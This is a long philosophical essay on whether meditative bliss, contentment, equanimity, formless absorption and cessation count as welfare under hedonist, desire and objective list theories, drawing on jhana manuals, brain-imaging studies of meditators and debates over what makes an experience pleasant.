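# Whether Meditative Bliss and Non-Hedonic Wellbeing Should Count as Welfare

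## Welfare, value functions and the meditative states at issue

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life, or a moment of a life, goes for the one living it. Two of the main theories are that welfare consists in pleasure and that it consists in getting what one wants. Reports from experienced meditators raise problems for both. Some meditators describe a bliss stronger than ordinary pleasure, calmer states that they rank higher, and gaps in consciousness that they rank highest of all. Anyone who wants to measure welfare has to decide how much such states are worth to the person who has them, which raises most of the disputed questions about what makes a life good.

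### Welfare and other kinds of value

Welfare is what is good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates this with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Moral goodness is also distinct from welfare. A gift to charity may be the right thing to do and may help the people who receive it, but whether giving it was good for the giver remains an open question. Something can also be good for a person without being a good thing. The encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain's health, which one can accept is good for him and still think it bad that he is healthy.

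Meaning is harder to separate from welfare, since people often call an experience meaningful when they think it did them good. Still, most philosophers who write on meaning distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007). Someone can make her life more meaningful by sacrificing her own welfare for other people's, as Mother Teresa is popularly thought to have done. Van Gogh's life may have gained meaning from the reception of his paintings after he died, when his welfare plausibly could no longer increase. So a meditator can call an absorption the most meaningful event of her life without claiming that it was the best thing for her.

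Welfare is also distinct from the total value of a world. A world might be better for containing beauty or a fair distribution of goods even if nobody's life goes better as a result. Welfarists deny this and hold that welfare is the only value. In 1903, G. E. Moore rejected the distinction between "good" and "good for". He argued that when I call pleasure "good for me", I can only mean that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is the only evaluative notion anyone needs.

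Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, shows how easily claims about what welfare is can be confused with claims about what is valuable. He reconstructs the classical utilitarians' argument (Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick) as three premises: welfare is the only thing desirable as an end, welfare consists in happiness, and happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Only the second and third concern the nature of welfare. Someone who rejects the first can agree that welfare consists entirely of bliss and still deny that a world full of motionless, blissful people is the best one.

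### Intrinsic and instrumental value

Money has instrumental value, which means it is good as a means to something else. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, a large pile of money would be worth nothing if nobody ever sold anything. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself. If someone spends the money on dinner, their enjoyment of it has intrinsic value if it would be worth having even if it led to nothing else. A theory of welfare is an account of which things are intrinsically good for a person.

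This matters a lot for meditation because calm is useful. A person who craves less will probably suffer less next week. The disputed question is whether calm has any value apart from such effects. A meditator who calls a state "the highest" doesn't settle it, because they may be ranking the state for how it is while it lasts, for how it affected the following ten years, or for both.

### The main theories

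Most discussions use a three-way division that Derek Parfit set out in 1984: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain or displeasure is bad. A hedonist therefore has to count two lives with the same pleasures and pains as equally good for the people who live them, even if one person knew or loved much more. Hedonists disagree about what makes an experience a pleasure. On a felt-quality theory, it is how the experience feels, and on an attitude theory, it is that the person likes or wants the experience while having it. Sumner finds both of these main answers among the classical utilitarians.

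Preference theory, often called desire theory, is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Fulfilling a desire counts whether or not the person feels satisfied. On this view, a woman who wants to have climbed Everest gains nothing from falsely believing that she did. Economists adopted the theory because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasures.

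Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person even if they bring no pleasure and no one wants them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples.

Perfectionism is the view that what is good for a person is developing their nature. It gives a reason for including items on the list. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, for example, then knowledge belongs there. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) illustrates the idea with a cactus, for which the good is whatever makes it flourish as a cactus. The 2020 work is a short survey from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that works on measuring and raising wellbeing.

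Experientialism is the view that only what a person experiences can affect that person's welfare. Hedonism is one version, and *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (van der Deijl, 2018) defends another, on which novelty, compassion and aesthetic value in experience add to welfare alongside pleasure. These three are examples of non-hedonic wellbeing, which is any part of welfare other than pleasure or the absence of pain.

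Experientialism spans more than one of Parfit's categories, and other views also fit them badly. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification. Parfit's division tends to obscure the difference between identifying which things are good and explaining why they are good. A hedonist and a preference theorist can agree that enjoyable experiences make a life go well, one because they are pleasant and the other because people want them. As long as people want what pleases them, nobody needs to settle this disagreement. Meditators matter here because they seem to offer cases where pleasure, wanting and ranking diverge.

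### What a value function adds

A value function assigns each outcome a number, so that one can rank the outcomes and choose the best. The utility functions that economists build from people's preferences are similar.

Someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high welfare on every plausible theory, as the Happier Lives Institute observes, and for most purposes that is enough. But a person who wants to maximise a value function also needs to specify how much wisdom makes up for how much lost joy. The function has to score every possible outcome, including lives that nobody would have thought to describe, and one of those may well score highest.

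An old thought experiment shows how the forcing works. Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and its duration, so the simplest hedonist function is a sum over the experiences in a life:

V = (i₁ × t₁) + (i₂ × t₂) + …

where *i* is the intensity of each experience, negative for pains, and *t* is how long it lasts. Now compare a rich human life of eighty years with the life of a barely sentient oyster that feels one very faint pleasure for as long as you like. Give the human an average intensity of 10 and the oyster 0.001 (the numbers are only for illustration). The human life scores 800. The oyster overtakes it after 800,000 years.

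Many people say that they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length. If they are right, welfare is not simply the sum of pleasure over a life. One could instead cap the total value of faint pleasures, count something besides pleasure, or follow Mill, who held that some pleasures are so much higher in quality that they are worth more than any amount of the lower kind. Some philosophers keep the sum and accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. Any welfare function implies an answer to this case. The same question arises for meditation, because a mild contentment that lasts for decades can also add up to a large total, though the meditator's life is far more attractive than the oyster's.

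Preference theories face a similar problem. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. The drug is free and always available. A function that adds up satisfied desires gives the addict a higher score with each dose. Counting only desires about one's life as a whole is one possible fix. The Happier Lives Institute reports Michael Plant's objection that, if people choose those desires for themselves, they can reach a perfect score by choosing ones that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire to have hair.

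Anyone measuring welfare over time must also decide whether the order of good and bad moments matters. Suppose one life starts badly and improves while another starts well and declines, and the moments in each add up to the same total. Some philosophers think the improving life is better, but simply adding up the moments ranks the two lives equally.

T. M. Scanlon thought that things such as success in one's aims and good personal relations matter, but he doubted that anyone could give a complete theory of how they compare, because too much depends on context. The standard reply is that people compare them all the time, for instance when they are offered a well-paid job far from their friends. I don't think that fully answers him, since people might make such comparisons case by case without following a single rule. But it does show that rough comparison is possible, and a measure of welfare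 may need only a rough function. Whether anyone ought to maximise that function is a separate question from what welfare consists in.

### Five kinds of state

The reports at issue concern five kinds of state. Some belong to the jhanas, a series of eight states of deep absorption that Buddhist texts describe.

| State | What it is | Feature that makes trouble | For which theory |
|---|---|---|---|
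| Meditative joy | Intense pleasure that arises in concentration, without any pleasant sight, sound or taste | The person sits still and achieves nothing outside the mind | Objective list theory, perfectionism |
| Contentment | A quiet sense that nothing is missing | The feeling is mild and few wants remain | Hedonism that weighs intensity; preference theory |
| Equanimity | A balanced state, without clinging to pleasant experiences or resisting unpleasant ones | The feeling may be neutral | Hedonism |
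| Formless absorption | Deep absorption in which awareness of the body and of ordinary objects falls away | Experience has very little content | Experientialism that counts goods besides pleasure; perfectionism |
| Cessation | A gap in consciousness in which, by report, the person experiences nothing | There is no experience to be good | Experientialism, including hedonism |

Hedonists can easily count meditative joy as welfare. *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts* (Framarin and Harris, 2021) cites a discourse in which the Buddha claims he can experience the peak of pleasure for seven days and nights without moving or speaking, and asks whether he or the king of Magadha lives in greater pleasure. Objective list theorists can also count this joy as good, since pleasure is usually on their list. The harder question for them is whether strong enough joy makes up for the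 friendships and discoveries the meditator misses.

Contentment poses a problem for preference theory because the claim that welfare is getting what one wants does not, by itself, specify whether to count satisfied or frustrated desires. Suppose one person wants three things and has all three, while another wants a hundred and has ninety. The second person is better off if we count satisfied desires (90 against 3), but the first is better off if we count frustrated ones (none against 10).

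Equanimity is a more direct test of hedonism. Buddhist writers classify feelings as pleasant, painful or neutral, and a hedonist who accepts that equanimity is neutral must assign it zero welfare, the same as a dull, painless moment. The hedonist can reply that equanimity is subtly pleasant. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond meditators' high ranking of the state, because relying on that ranking alone would treat "pleasant" as a synonym for "good".

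Formless absorption is a problem for people who reject hedonism but still hold that only experiences contribute to welfare. The goods that van der Deijl adds seem to need some content, since compassion is for someone and aesthetic value usually attaches to something that one perceives or imagines. It is unclear which goods remain in a state without such content, unless one stipulates that peace or spaciousness is also a good.

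During cessation, no experience remains. A preference theorist can still easily count it as good for a meditator who wanted it, because she got what she wanted. An experientialist can count only the experiences that come before and after it.

Scholars draw three different conclusions from Buddhist philosophy about which theory of welfare is correct. Framarin and Harris argue that much of the tradition is compatible with both hedonism and desire theory and committed to neither. The warnings against pleasure in the texts are mostly instrumental, because they concern how sense pleasure feeds craving. The texts can leave the foundations open, just as two doctors, one a hedonist and one a desire theorist, can treat a patient's pain without discussing why pain is bad.

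In *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, Hidalgo argues that Abhidharma, an early Buddhist school, implies hedonism. Abhidharma holds that only simple, momentary properties ultimately exist. Persons, friendships and desires are composites, so they cannot be ultimately good, and of the simple properties, only pleasant feeling seems good in itself. Hidalgo admits that he has no conclusive argument for this last step, and someone impressed by equanimity would reject it.

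Breyer (2015), in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, takes the cessation of suffering to be the only intrinsic good in the Pāli tradition. This doesn't straightforwardly support the bottom row of the table, because suffering can end while a person is awake and conscious, and a gap in consciousness is only one way to be without suffering for a while. Framarin and Harris note a related puzzle in the texts, which call nirvana the highest happiness even though all feeling, including pleasant feeling, stops in final nirvana.

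### The order of the decisions

A person building a welfare measure meets the questions in roughly this order, because each answer narrows the ones after it.

1. **What the states are.** Before scoring anything, one needs to know whether the reports pick out distinct experiences, and how far to trust people who trained for years in a tradition that told them what to expect.
2. **Whether they are pleasures.** If equanimity has a subtle pleasantness, hedonism can absorb it. This also depends on whether pleasure is a way of feeling or a matter of liking.
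3. **Where the scale starts and stops.** Somebody has to fix the zero and decide whether there is a top. Tranquilism, which the Center on Long-Term Risk puts forward as a way to think about wellbeing and experience, makes freedom from craving enough for a flawless moment, bliss or no bliss.
4. **Whether wanting matters.** A person with few desires might be very well off, or might just have a short list.
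5. **Whether welfare requires experience.** Cessation is the test, and a yes leaves it with instrumental value at most.
6. **What else counts.** Knowledge, friendship and contact with reality are the main candidates, and Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that simulates any life one likes, is the usual argument for them.
7. **How to measure.** The wording of a question already favours a theory. High income, for example, does more for people's satisfaction with their lives than for how they feel from moment to moment, so a survey about one gives different advice from a survey about the other.
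8. **How to combine.** Few people will be certain of a single theory by this stage, and they still need one ranking.
9. **What maximising does.** Whoever picks the highest-scoring outcome gets an extreme case of whatever the function rewards. If that turns out to be the oyster, or a population that wants only to have hair, one of the earlier answers was probably wrong.

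## Describing the absorption states and judging the reports

The first jhana has several distinct mental qualities, and jhana teachers describe the later states mostly by which of these have dropped out. Sparby and Sacchet (2024), in *Toward a Unified Account of Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation*, compared eight modern manuals that cover the whole sequence, all by writers linked to Theravāda, the oldest surviving Buddhist school. These writers agree much more about the order of events than about how extreme the events have to be.

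### The eight states in order

To reach the first jhana, a meditator settles attention on one object, often the breath, until it stays there with little effort. Most manuals distinguish directing the mind to the object from keeping it there, and both are present at this stage. The meditator also feels joy (*pīti*) and pleasure (*sukha*). Joy is energetic and often bodily, ranging from goosebumps to a feeling that the whole body is charged. Pleasure is a quieter happiness or contentment. The usual obstacles, such as desire, hatred and doubt, have weakened or gone.

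In the second jhana, the meditator no longer has to direct attention or hold it in place, but joy and pleasure remain. Ajahn Brahm, a monk who wrote one of the manuals, says that in the first jhana the mind grabs at the bliss and then lets it go, a "wobble" that stops in the second.

In the third jhana, joy disappears or changes into something calmer. The main quality is now pleasure, a contentment that can seem to fill everything.

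All eight manuals agree that pleasure also disappears in the fourth jhana, while equanimity remains. Leigh Brasington, another of the teachers, calls the state an even-mindedness with neither pleasure nor pain. Brahm writes that nothing in it "experiences happiness or discomfort", and in the same passage describes a sense of perfection. The breath becomes very faint, and in some accounts the meditator stops perceiving the outside world.

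The traditional formula removes joy first and pleasure second. On this account, the strongest joy comes near the beginning, and the meditator gives it up to go further. This may surprise someone who has heard that jhana is bliss and expects the bliss to keep growing.

The last four jhanas are the formless ones. In most manuals, they all keep the equanimity and unified attention of the fourth, while the object of attention changes. In the fifth, the object is boundless space. In the sixth, the meditator turns to the awareness of that space, which also seems boundless. The object of the seventh is nothingness, which resembles the sense of absence when you expect to find something and it isn't there. The eighth is called "neither perception nor non-perception". Brahm takes this to mean a trace of perception so faint that it isn't a perception of anything, even of absence. Practitioners also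 describe a state beyond these eight, called cessation. Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) studied it in a group of meditators in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*.

### How deep a state has to be

The manuals disagree about whether a person in jhana can think, hear sounds, feel their body, notice time passing or have a sense of being a separate self. Much of the disagreement comes from which Buddhist texts a teacher follows. Sparby and Sacchet read the early discourses as describing a fairly light absorption, and the *Visuddhimagga*, a commentary from about 500 CE, as describing a far more radical one. They propose three types of jhana.

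| | Light | Intermediate | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Possible, sometimes frequent | Rare and short | None after the first jhana |
| Body | Present | Present, but may fade into the background | Gone |
| Joy | Increases without a surge | Surges in the first or second jhana | Extremely intense in the first jhana |
| Observing the state from inside | Easy | Possible with some effort | Impossible; the meditator identifies its qualities afterwards |

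The types differ most at the start. By the fourth jhana so much has dropped away that the three look more alike.

Teachers also draw the boundaries between states in different places. Brasington treats a surge of joy as the main sign that someone has entered the first jhana, but three of the other manuals put the peak of joy in the second. Sparby and Sacchet suggest that the teachers may be dividing up the same underlying experience differently. If so, when one school's students rate their "bliss in the first jhana", they might be rating what another school calls the second jhana.

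Some practitioners insist that only the deep states are true jhanas. Researchers can measure welfare without settling this dispute, but they need to record which state each person was in. Otherwise, a few minutes of gentle happiness and an overwhelming joy in which the person loses awareness of their body could both be recorded as "first jhana".

### What the brain studies found

Until recently, nearly all the brain imaging of jhana came from single meditators. Ganesan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, analysed 27 scans of one man over five days and found that activity in the thalamus and several networks of the cortex was fairly consistent from one run to the next. Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, used the same man's scans. They found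 that during jhana he spent more time in a pattern where activity in part of the default mode network, which is associated with thinking about oneself, moved in opposition to activity in the rest of the brain. These results are good evidence that one very experienced teacher can do something repeatable, but they can't show that other people do the same thing.

Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, ran the first group study of the jhanas with 7-tesla functional MRI, which uses a very strong magnet to track brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 20 meditators with an average of about 17 years and 20,500 hours of practice. The meditators lay with eyes closed and went through the eight jhanas in order, pressing a button at each transition. A full run took about 34 minutes on average,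 four times as long as the man in the single-case studies usually needed.

For comparison, the same people counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled events from the past week. Yang and colleagues didn't use ordinary rest as a control because experienced meditators may start meditating when told to rest.

Their main measure was how closely activity in each tiny patch of the brain synchronizes with activity in the patches around it, which they treat as a sign of how active the area is. As the meditators moved through the jhanas, this measure rose in areas towards the back of the brain, including those involved in vision, bodily sensation and movement. It fell in prefrontal and orbitofrontal areas at the front, and in parts of the brainstem that regulate arousal. The earlier case study had found the same shift from front to back.

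Yang and colleagues also looked at how the brain's networks relate to each other. Ordinarily there is a gradient from regions that handle the senses to those that handle more abstract thought. This gradient was flatter in jhana than in the control tasks, with no significant trend from one jhana to the next. A measure of large-scale activity patterns across the cortex fell from the first jhana to about the fifth and then recovered, whereas the case study had found an increase. The difference may come from averaging over many people, but it shows that data from one meditator can't settle much.

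Yang and colleagues released the group study as a preprint in November 2025. In a later preprint, *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation*, Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used scans from the same 20 people to train software to tell which of two conditions a scan came from. They tested it on participants whose scans it had not trained on. Over 19 comparisons, it was right about 66% of the time on average. It did best at telling the first jhana from the sixth (74%) and worse with neighbouring states such as the second and third (62%). These figures may be slightly too high, because Kumar and colleagues used results from the test participants to decide how many brain regions to keep in the model.

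The software did about as well as chance at telling the fourth jhana from the control tasks, scoring 54% against counting and 49% against the memory task, although it could tell the fourth jhana from the fifth 72% of the time. Equanimity replaces pleasure in the fourth jhana, so these results weaken the case that a scanner could confirm reports of equanimity. The results don't show that the meditators were mistaken. The measure may miss whatever separates the state from ordinary thinking, or 20 people may be too few to show the difference.

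The two analyses of these scans also seem hard to reconcile on the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem area involved in alertness. Yang and colleagues found that its activity declined across the jhanas and interpreted this as part of a move towards calm. Kumar and colleagues found higher values there in jhana than in the memory task and interpreted its growing role in the later states as calm wakefulness. Both interpretations are plausible, which suggests that we can't learn much from them.

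In *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025), Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues used a better control, because their participants were meditating in both conditions. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten meditators on a ten-day silent retreat, comparing the first four jhanas with ordinary mindfulness of breathing. The meditators averaged 8,820 hours of practice. They reported that their senses faded more in jhana than in mindfulness, and more with each successive jhana. In jhana, their breathing slowed and their brain signals became more varied but less chaotic. Mago and colleagues interpret this as a move towards "criticality", a balance between order and disorder that may make a brain both stable and flexible. They acknowledge that neuroscientists have not agreed on how to measure criticality.

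They also played the meditators sequences of vowels with an occasional wrong ending. The brain normally reacts to such a surprise even when a person is attending to something else. Because the participants reported that their senses had faded, Mago and colleagues initially predicted a weaker reaction in jhana. The two preregistered tests found no significant difference, and further tests over more electrodes found a slightly stronger reaction (p = 0.037 and p = 0.049). I wouldn't put much weight on the increase, but there was no sign of the predicted drop. The reports may still describe the experience accurately, since a brain can register a sound that the person doesn't notice, but it would be wrong to take them to mean that the brain had stopped processing sound.

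### From brain maps to feelings

These measurements don't show how good a jhana feels, so researchers depend on ratings for that. But the ratings in the group study can't be used to compare the states. Yang and colleagues asked about bliss and joy only for the first two jhanas, contentment for the third, equanimity for the fourth and formlessness for the last four. If a participant rated bliss 9 out of 10 in the second jhana and equanimity 9 out of 10 in the fourth, the two states might not have felt equally good, because the ratings measure different things. Nobody rated bliss in the fourth jhana, so the study also can't test the traditional claim that bliss has gone by then.

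The participants rated every state for how well it matched the defining features of that jhana. They gave these ratings after the whole run, so they were recalling the first jhana roughly half an hour and seven states later. A high score could come from a vivid experience that fits the traditional description, or from a person who knows the description well and remembers the experience accordingly.

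The button presses raise another problem, because Brahm holds that nobody can make a decision inside a jhana. If he is right, a meditator who presses a button has left the absorption, at least briefly. Yang and colleagues classed 18 of their participants as practising intermediate jhana and only two deep jhana, so we can probably learn little from the results about the states Brahm has in mind. One participant skipped the last two presses because they would have disrupted the meditation. The man in the case studies did the same, so Ganesan and colleagues had to treat his sixth, seventh and eighth jhanas as one state.

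Yang and colleagues tried to infer mental processes from the scans by comparing their brain maps with maps from Neurosynth, a database that links patterns of activity to the topics of published studies. The jhana maps resembled those for attention, planning and mental imagery, and were opposite to those for fear, stress and anxiety. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that negative emotion decreased.

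But the maps for "emotion", "mood" and "valence" (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) were also on the negative side. By the same reasoning, the meditators should have had less feeling of every sort, including in the early jhanas they described as blissful. More likely, the maps are a poor guide to feeling, because one brain region takes part in many mental processes and activity there doesn't show which is happening.

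Findings about the brain's reward areas don't support a claim about how intense the pleasure was either. Ganesan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hagerty and colleagues that linked jhana to activity in these areas, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex. In the group study, orbitofrontal activity was lower in jhana than in the control tasks. The two studies used different measures and comparisons, so their results don't flatly contradict each other.

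Researchers would learn more by comparing jhana with something the same people greatly enjoy, such as their favourite music, and asking the same question about both. Counting backwards in fives is not very enjoyable, so differences in brain activity between jhana and counting could reflect the pleasure of jhana, but they could also reflect the boredom, effort or use of numbers involved in counting.

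### Trusting the meditators

This leaves the meditators' own reports as the main evidence. The case for believing them resembles the case for believing people with migraine. Doctors can't see how much a migraine hurts, and they diagnose it mainly from what patients tell them. They are right to trust these reports, because patients who have never met describe similar symptoms and behave accordingly, for example by lying down in a dark room. If a scanner can't confirm how good jhana feels, that is no more reason to dismiss the reports than it is with migraine.

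Meditators describe similar things, often very forcefully. For *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, Brahinsky, Mago and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten jhana practitioners after a retreat. One compared the body in jhana to a power plant and spoke of bones "shattered by intense joy". The researchers propose that concentrating on an object makes the brain more confident in its perception of it, which feels good. The good feeling makes concentration easier, which strengthens the perception further, and letting go of deliberate control supports this loop. They haven't measured such a loop directly, but it would explain how strong pleasure could arise in someone sitting still and attending to their breath.

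Migraine is an imperfect comparison because most jhana practitioners have learned what is supposed to happen, while few people study a description of migraine before their first attack. One interviewee enters the first jhana by silently setting an intention that includes a traditional description of it, "a happiness born of seclusion". When that person reports happiness, it is hard to tell how much the phrase contributed.

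The same problem may affect the manuals. Their writers agree closely on joy, pleasure and equanimity, which the traditional formula specifies, but much less on details it leaves out. Brasington feels the fourth jhana below the belly, while Paul Dennison, who wrote another of the manuals, locates it at the top of the head. Perhaps bodily location just varies between people, but we would also expect this pattern if some of the agreement came from the formula.

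Expecting bliss can lead someone to describe a mild calm as bliss, in which case the report is wrong and a measure based on it will be too high. But the expectation can also produce actual bliss, and then the report is accurate, because pleasure that comes from suggestion is still pleasure.

Evidence from outside Buddhism would help, since people there have learned different descriptions. Sparby and Sacchet cite work that finds similar structures in yogic and Christian accounts of deep concentration. Brahinsky and colleagues compared jhana with speaking in tongues, a Christian practice of praying by letting out unplanned sounds. They showed a conference audience a few quotations with the religious wording removed and asked which practice each came from. The audience split about evenly. The two practices may share an underlying process, or people may describe many kinds of intense experience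 in much the same words, in which case similar descriptions are weak evidence of a similar state. A few quotations that the researchers picked themselves aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The choice of participants is a more ordinary reason for doubt. People who find jhana disappointing are unlikely to put in 20,000 hours. Nineteen of the 20 people in the group study were men, and all 20 came from established meditation communities. In the study by Mago and colleagues, the retreat teacher, Shaila Catherine, personally invited every participant. She also co-authored that study and the interview study, and wrote one of the eight manuals. It makes sense to ask a teacher who her most capable students are, but those students know what she teaches and may not want to tell her colleagues that nothing much happened. Teachers who sell books and retreats also have a financial reason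 to present the states as extraordinary.

Independent checks are scarce because the field is small. Matthew Sacchet, who directs a meditation research programme at Massachusetts General Hospital, co-authored the manual review and every brain study described here except Hagerty's.

On the deep interpretation of jhana, nobody can examine the state while it lasts, so every report of it is a memory. Experienced meditators can still forget, or fill gaps in their memory with what they have read, even though they may well be better than most people at noticing what they feel.

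How far to trust the reports therefore depends on the claim. There is good evidence that some people can enter unusual states deliberately and repeatedly. The early jhanas probably also contain intense joy. The claim that this joy exceeds every ordinary pleasure is less certain, because meditators have to compare it with pleasures they remember from years ago. The claim that the fourth jhana is better than the second has the weakest support. Meditators may rank the states partly by how useful they are, and may also be repeating what they were taught, since Buddhist teachers present the later states as more refined. We also can't easily check the ranking against behaviour, because meditators' reasons for not seeking the states constantly may have nothing to do with how good the states are. Better-worded questionnaires could partly separate how a state felt from how useful it was.

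### How many people get there, and at what cost

The number of learners who reach jhana depends heavily on how jhana is defined. Under the lightest definition, a meditator has entered the first jhana once some joy appears after a few minutes of concentration. Brasington reports reaching a state with no feeling, bodily sensation or sense of time only after almost five months on retreat. A teacher who uses the light definition could truthfully claim a high success rate even if hardly any students reached the deep states.

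The brain studies can't give a rate for either, because the researchers recruited people who had already succeeded. Mago and colleagues still gave these participants six days of silent retreat before recording anything, and left out the formless jhanas because the participants could reach the first four more reliably. This suggests that mastery of all eight is rare, but it doesn't show how rare.

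The same selection also hides harm. One of the practitioners whom Brahinsky and colleagues interviewed found the first few entries into jhana terrifying, and two of the manuals warn that the nothingness of the seventh jhana can provoke fear. These people kept meditating, but someone who had a breakdown on a first retreat and never meditated again would not appear in any of these samples. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to start with everyone who signs up to learn, keep following those who drop out, and distinguish a frightening hour from months of being unable to work.

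These unknown rates matter as soon as anyone asks whether teaching jhana would raise welfare, as opposed to how good it is for those who have it. A simple estimate of the average gain per learner would be:

G = (p × B) − (h × C) − T

Here *p* is the share of learners who reach the state, *B* is the average benefit to each of them, *h* is the share who suffer lasting harm, *C* is the average severity of that harm, and *T* is the value lost by spending time on practice. Suppose *B* is 50 and *C* is 100. Even if *T* were zero, teaching would do good on average only if more than two people reached the state for every one who suffered lasting harm. Settling how good jhana feels would determine *B* but would not reduce the uncertainty about *p* and *h*.

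## Testing whether the states are good because they feel pleasant

Hedonists can count equanimity as part of welfare only if it is pleasant. Whether it is pleasant depends partly on what makes any experience a pleasure. Philosophers usually discuss that question using more ordinary examples, such as lemonade, wine and the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard.

### What makes an experience a pleasure

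The simplest felt-quality theory treats pleasure as a single feeling, like nausea. We can't define nausea for someone who has never had it, but we can list its usual causes. The usual causes of pleasure, however, don't seem to produce one feeling. Derek Parfit compared satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality that they share.

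Philosophers call this the heterogeneity objection, and it depends on a broad use of the word "pleasure". Locke used the word for any delight, as *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* points out, and Sidgwick included the most refined intellectual satisfactions. Anyone who counts a quiet absorption as a pleasure also needs the broad use, so they can't avoid the objection by restricting the word to bodily pleasures.

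Attitude theorists accept the objection and conclude that what pleasures have in common is that the person likes or wants them. Roger Crisp worked out a version of this view in a 2003 workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*. The person must want the experience itself, while she is having it. Someone can enjoy a whiff of perfume while knowing that more of it would make her sick, so her pleasure can't consist in wanting the smell to continue.

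The meditator must also want the experience because of how it feels. Crisp imagined an artist who finds creative work acutely stressful but wants the experience for its own sake, perhaps because she believes it is valuable. Her stress is not a pleasure, even though she wants the experience. Meditators who have learned that equanimity is a high attainment may likewise want it because they believe it is valuable, not because of how it feels.

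Crisp had changed his mind by the time he published the finished paper. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) and a book from the same year, he defended a felt-quality theory on which enjoyment is like colour. Basking in the sun and drinking cold lemonade feel different, but each is a specific way for an experience to be enjoyable, just as red and blue are both colours despite having no shade in common.

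Heathwood, in a review of Crisp's book *Reasons and the Good*, objects that this leaves the main thing unexplained. It seems reasonable to ask why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones are not, even though few people mind if there is no answer to why red is a colour.

Heathwood prefers an attitude theory, but he admits that felt-quality theories seem strong for intense pain, since it is hard to believe that stepping on a tack hurts only because of our attitude to it. They seem weaker for a professional wine taster who has stopped enjoying the wine by the hundredth sip. She can still classify the wines correctly, so presumably they taste the same to her and she has just stopped liking the taste.

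Other defenders of felt quality answer the heterogeneity objection differently. Smuts (2011) argues in *The feels good theory of pleasure* that the objection poses no real problem. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defends the view that pleasures share a single feeling, which most philosophers had given up on. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure*, finds no clear evidence from introspection or science that pleasures lack a common quality. If they do lack one, he thinks we should conclude that there are several kinds of pleasant feeling, a much smaller concession than giving up on feeling altogether.

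Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow Hedonism*, avoids the objection by counting how good or bad a person's whole experience feels at a moment, which he calls its hedonic level. Parfit's examples are only parts of experiences, picked out by what they are about or what caused them. They don't need to share a feeling, because all that matters is that they tend to raise the hedonic level of the person who has them. We can usually tell roughly what our level is when somebody asks "How are you?", though Tännsjö allows that we can get it wrong, especially when comparing now with earlier. He also thinks attitude theorists have the explanation backwards, since we like a state because it feels pleasant.

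This version suits meditation well because deep absorption is more like a mood than like enjoying a particular thing, and a hedonic level doesn't have to be about anything.

### Joy, contentment and equanimity

Both kinds of theory count meditative joy as a pleasure, at least at first, because it feels very good and most people who have it presumably like it. The theories diverge if a meditator tires of it. Suppose that after ten years she finds the joy of the first jhana agitating, although her body feels as charged as before. An attitude theorist can say that the joy has become less of a pleasure for her, as the wine did for the taster. Pleasure alone would then explain why she ranks calmer states higher. A felt-quality theorist has to say either that the feeling has changed after all or that it is as pleasant as ever and she has some other reason for preferring calmer states.

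Contentment is easy to underrate because it is mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure warns against thinking only of sweets and caresses, since most pleasure is the background mood of a cheerful person. Small differences in that mood add up and matter most to how a life feels. A felt-quality theorist can therefore give contentment a low score per minute and still conclude that it adds more to a life than joy does.

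An attitude theorist has more trouble with contentment. Feeling that nothing is missing means not wanting anything to change, which is also true of someone staring blankly out of a train window, so contentment is a pleasure only if the person also likes the experience. It is also hard to say how much a contented person likes it. Crisp's draft mentions felt satisfaction at having something and disappointment at not having it as two signs of a strong desire. A contented meditator may show plenty of satisfaction but no disappointment when the state ends, so the two signs can conflict.

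Equanimity can mean a neutral feeling or a way of relating to feelings. The feeling in the fourth jhana is supposedly neutral. But Hidalgo also quotes a discourse in which a trained disciple feels pleasure without lusting after it, and then pain without grieving. That disciple has equanimity even though his feelings are not neutral.

On a felt-quality theory, the disciple's pain is still unpleasant, and his equanimity only prevents the grief that would have come on top of it. On an attitude theory, a sensation that he truly doesn't mind may not be unpleasant at all.

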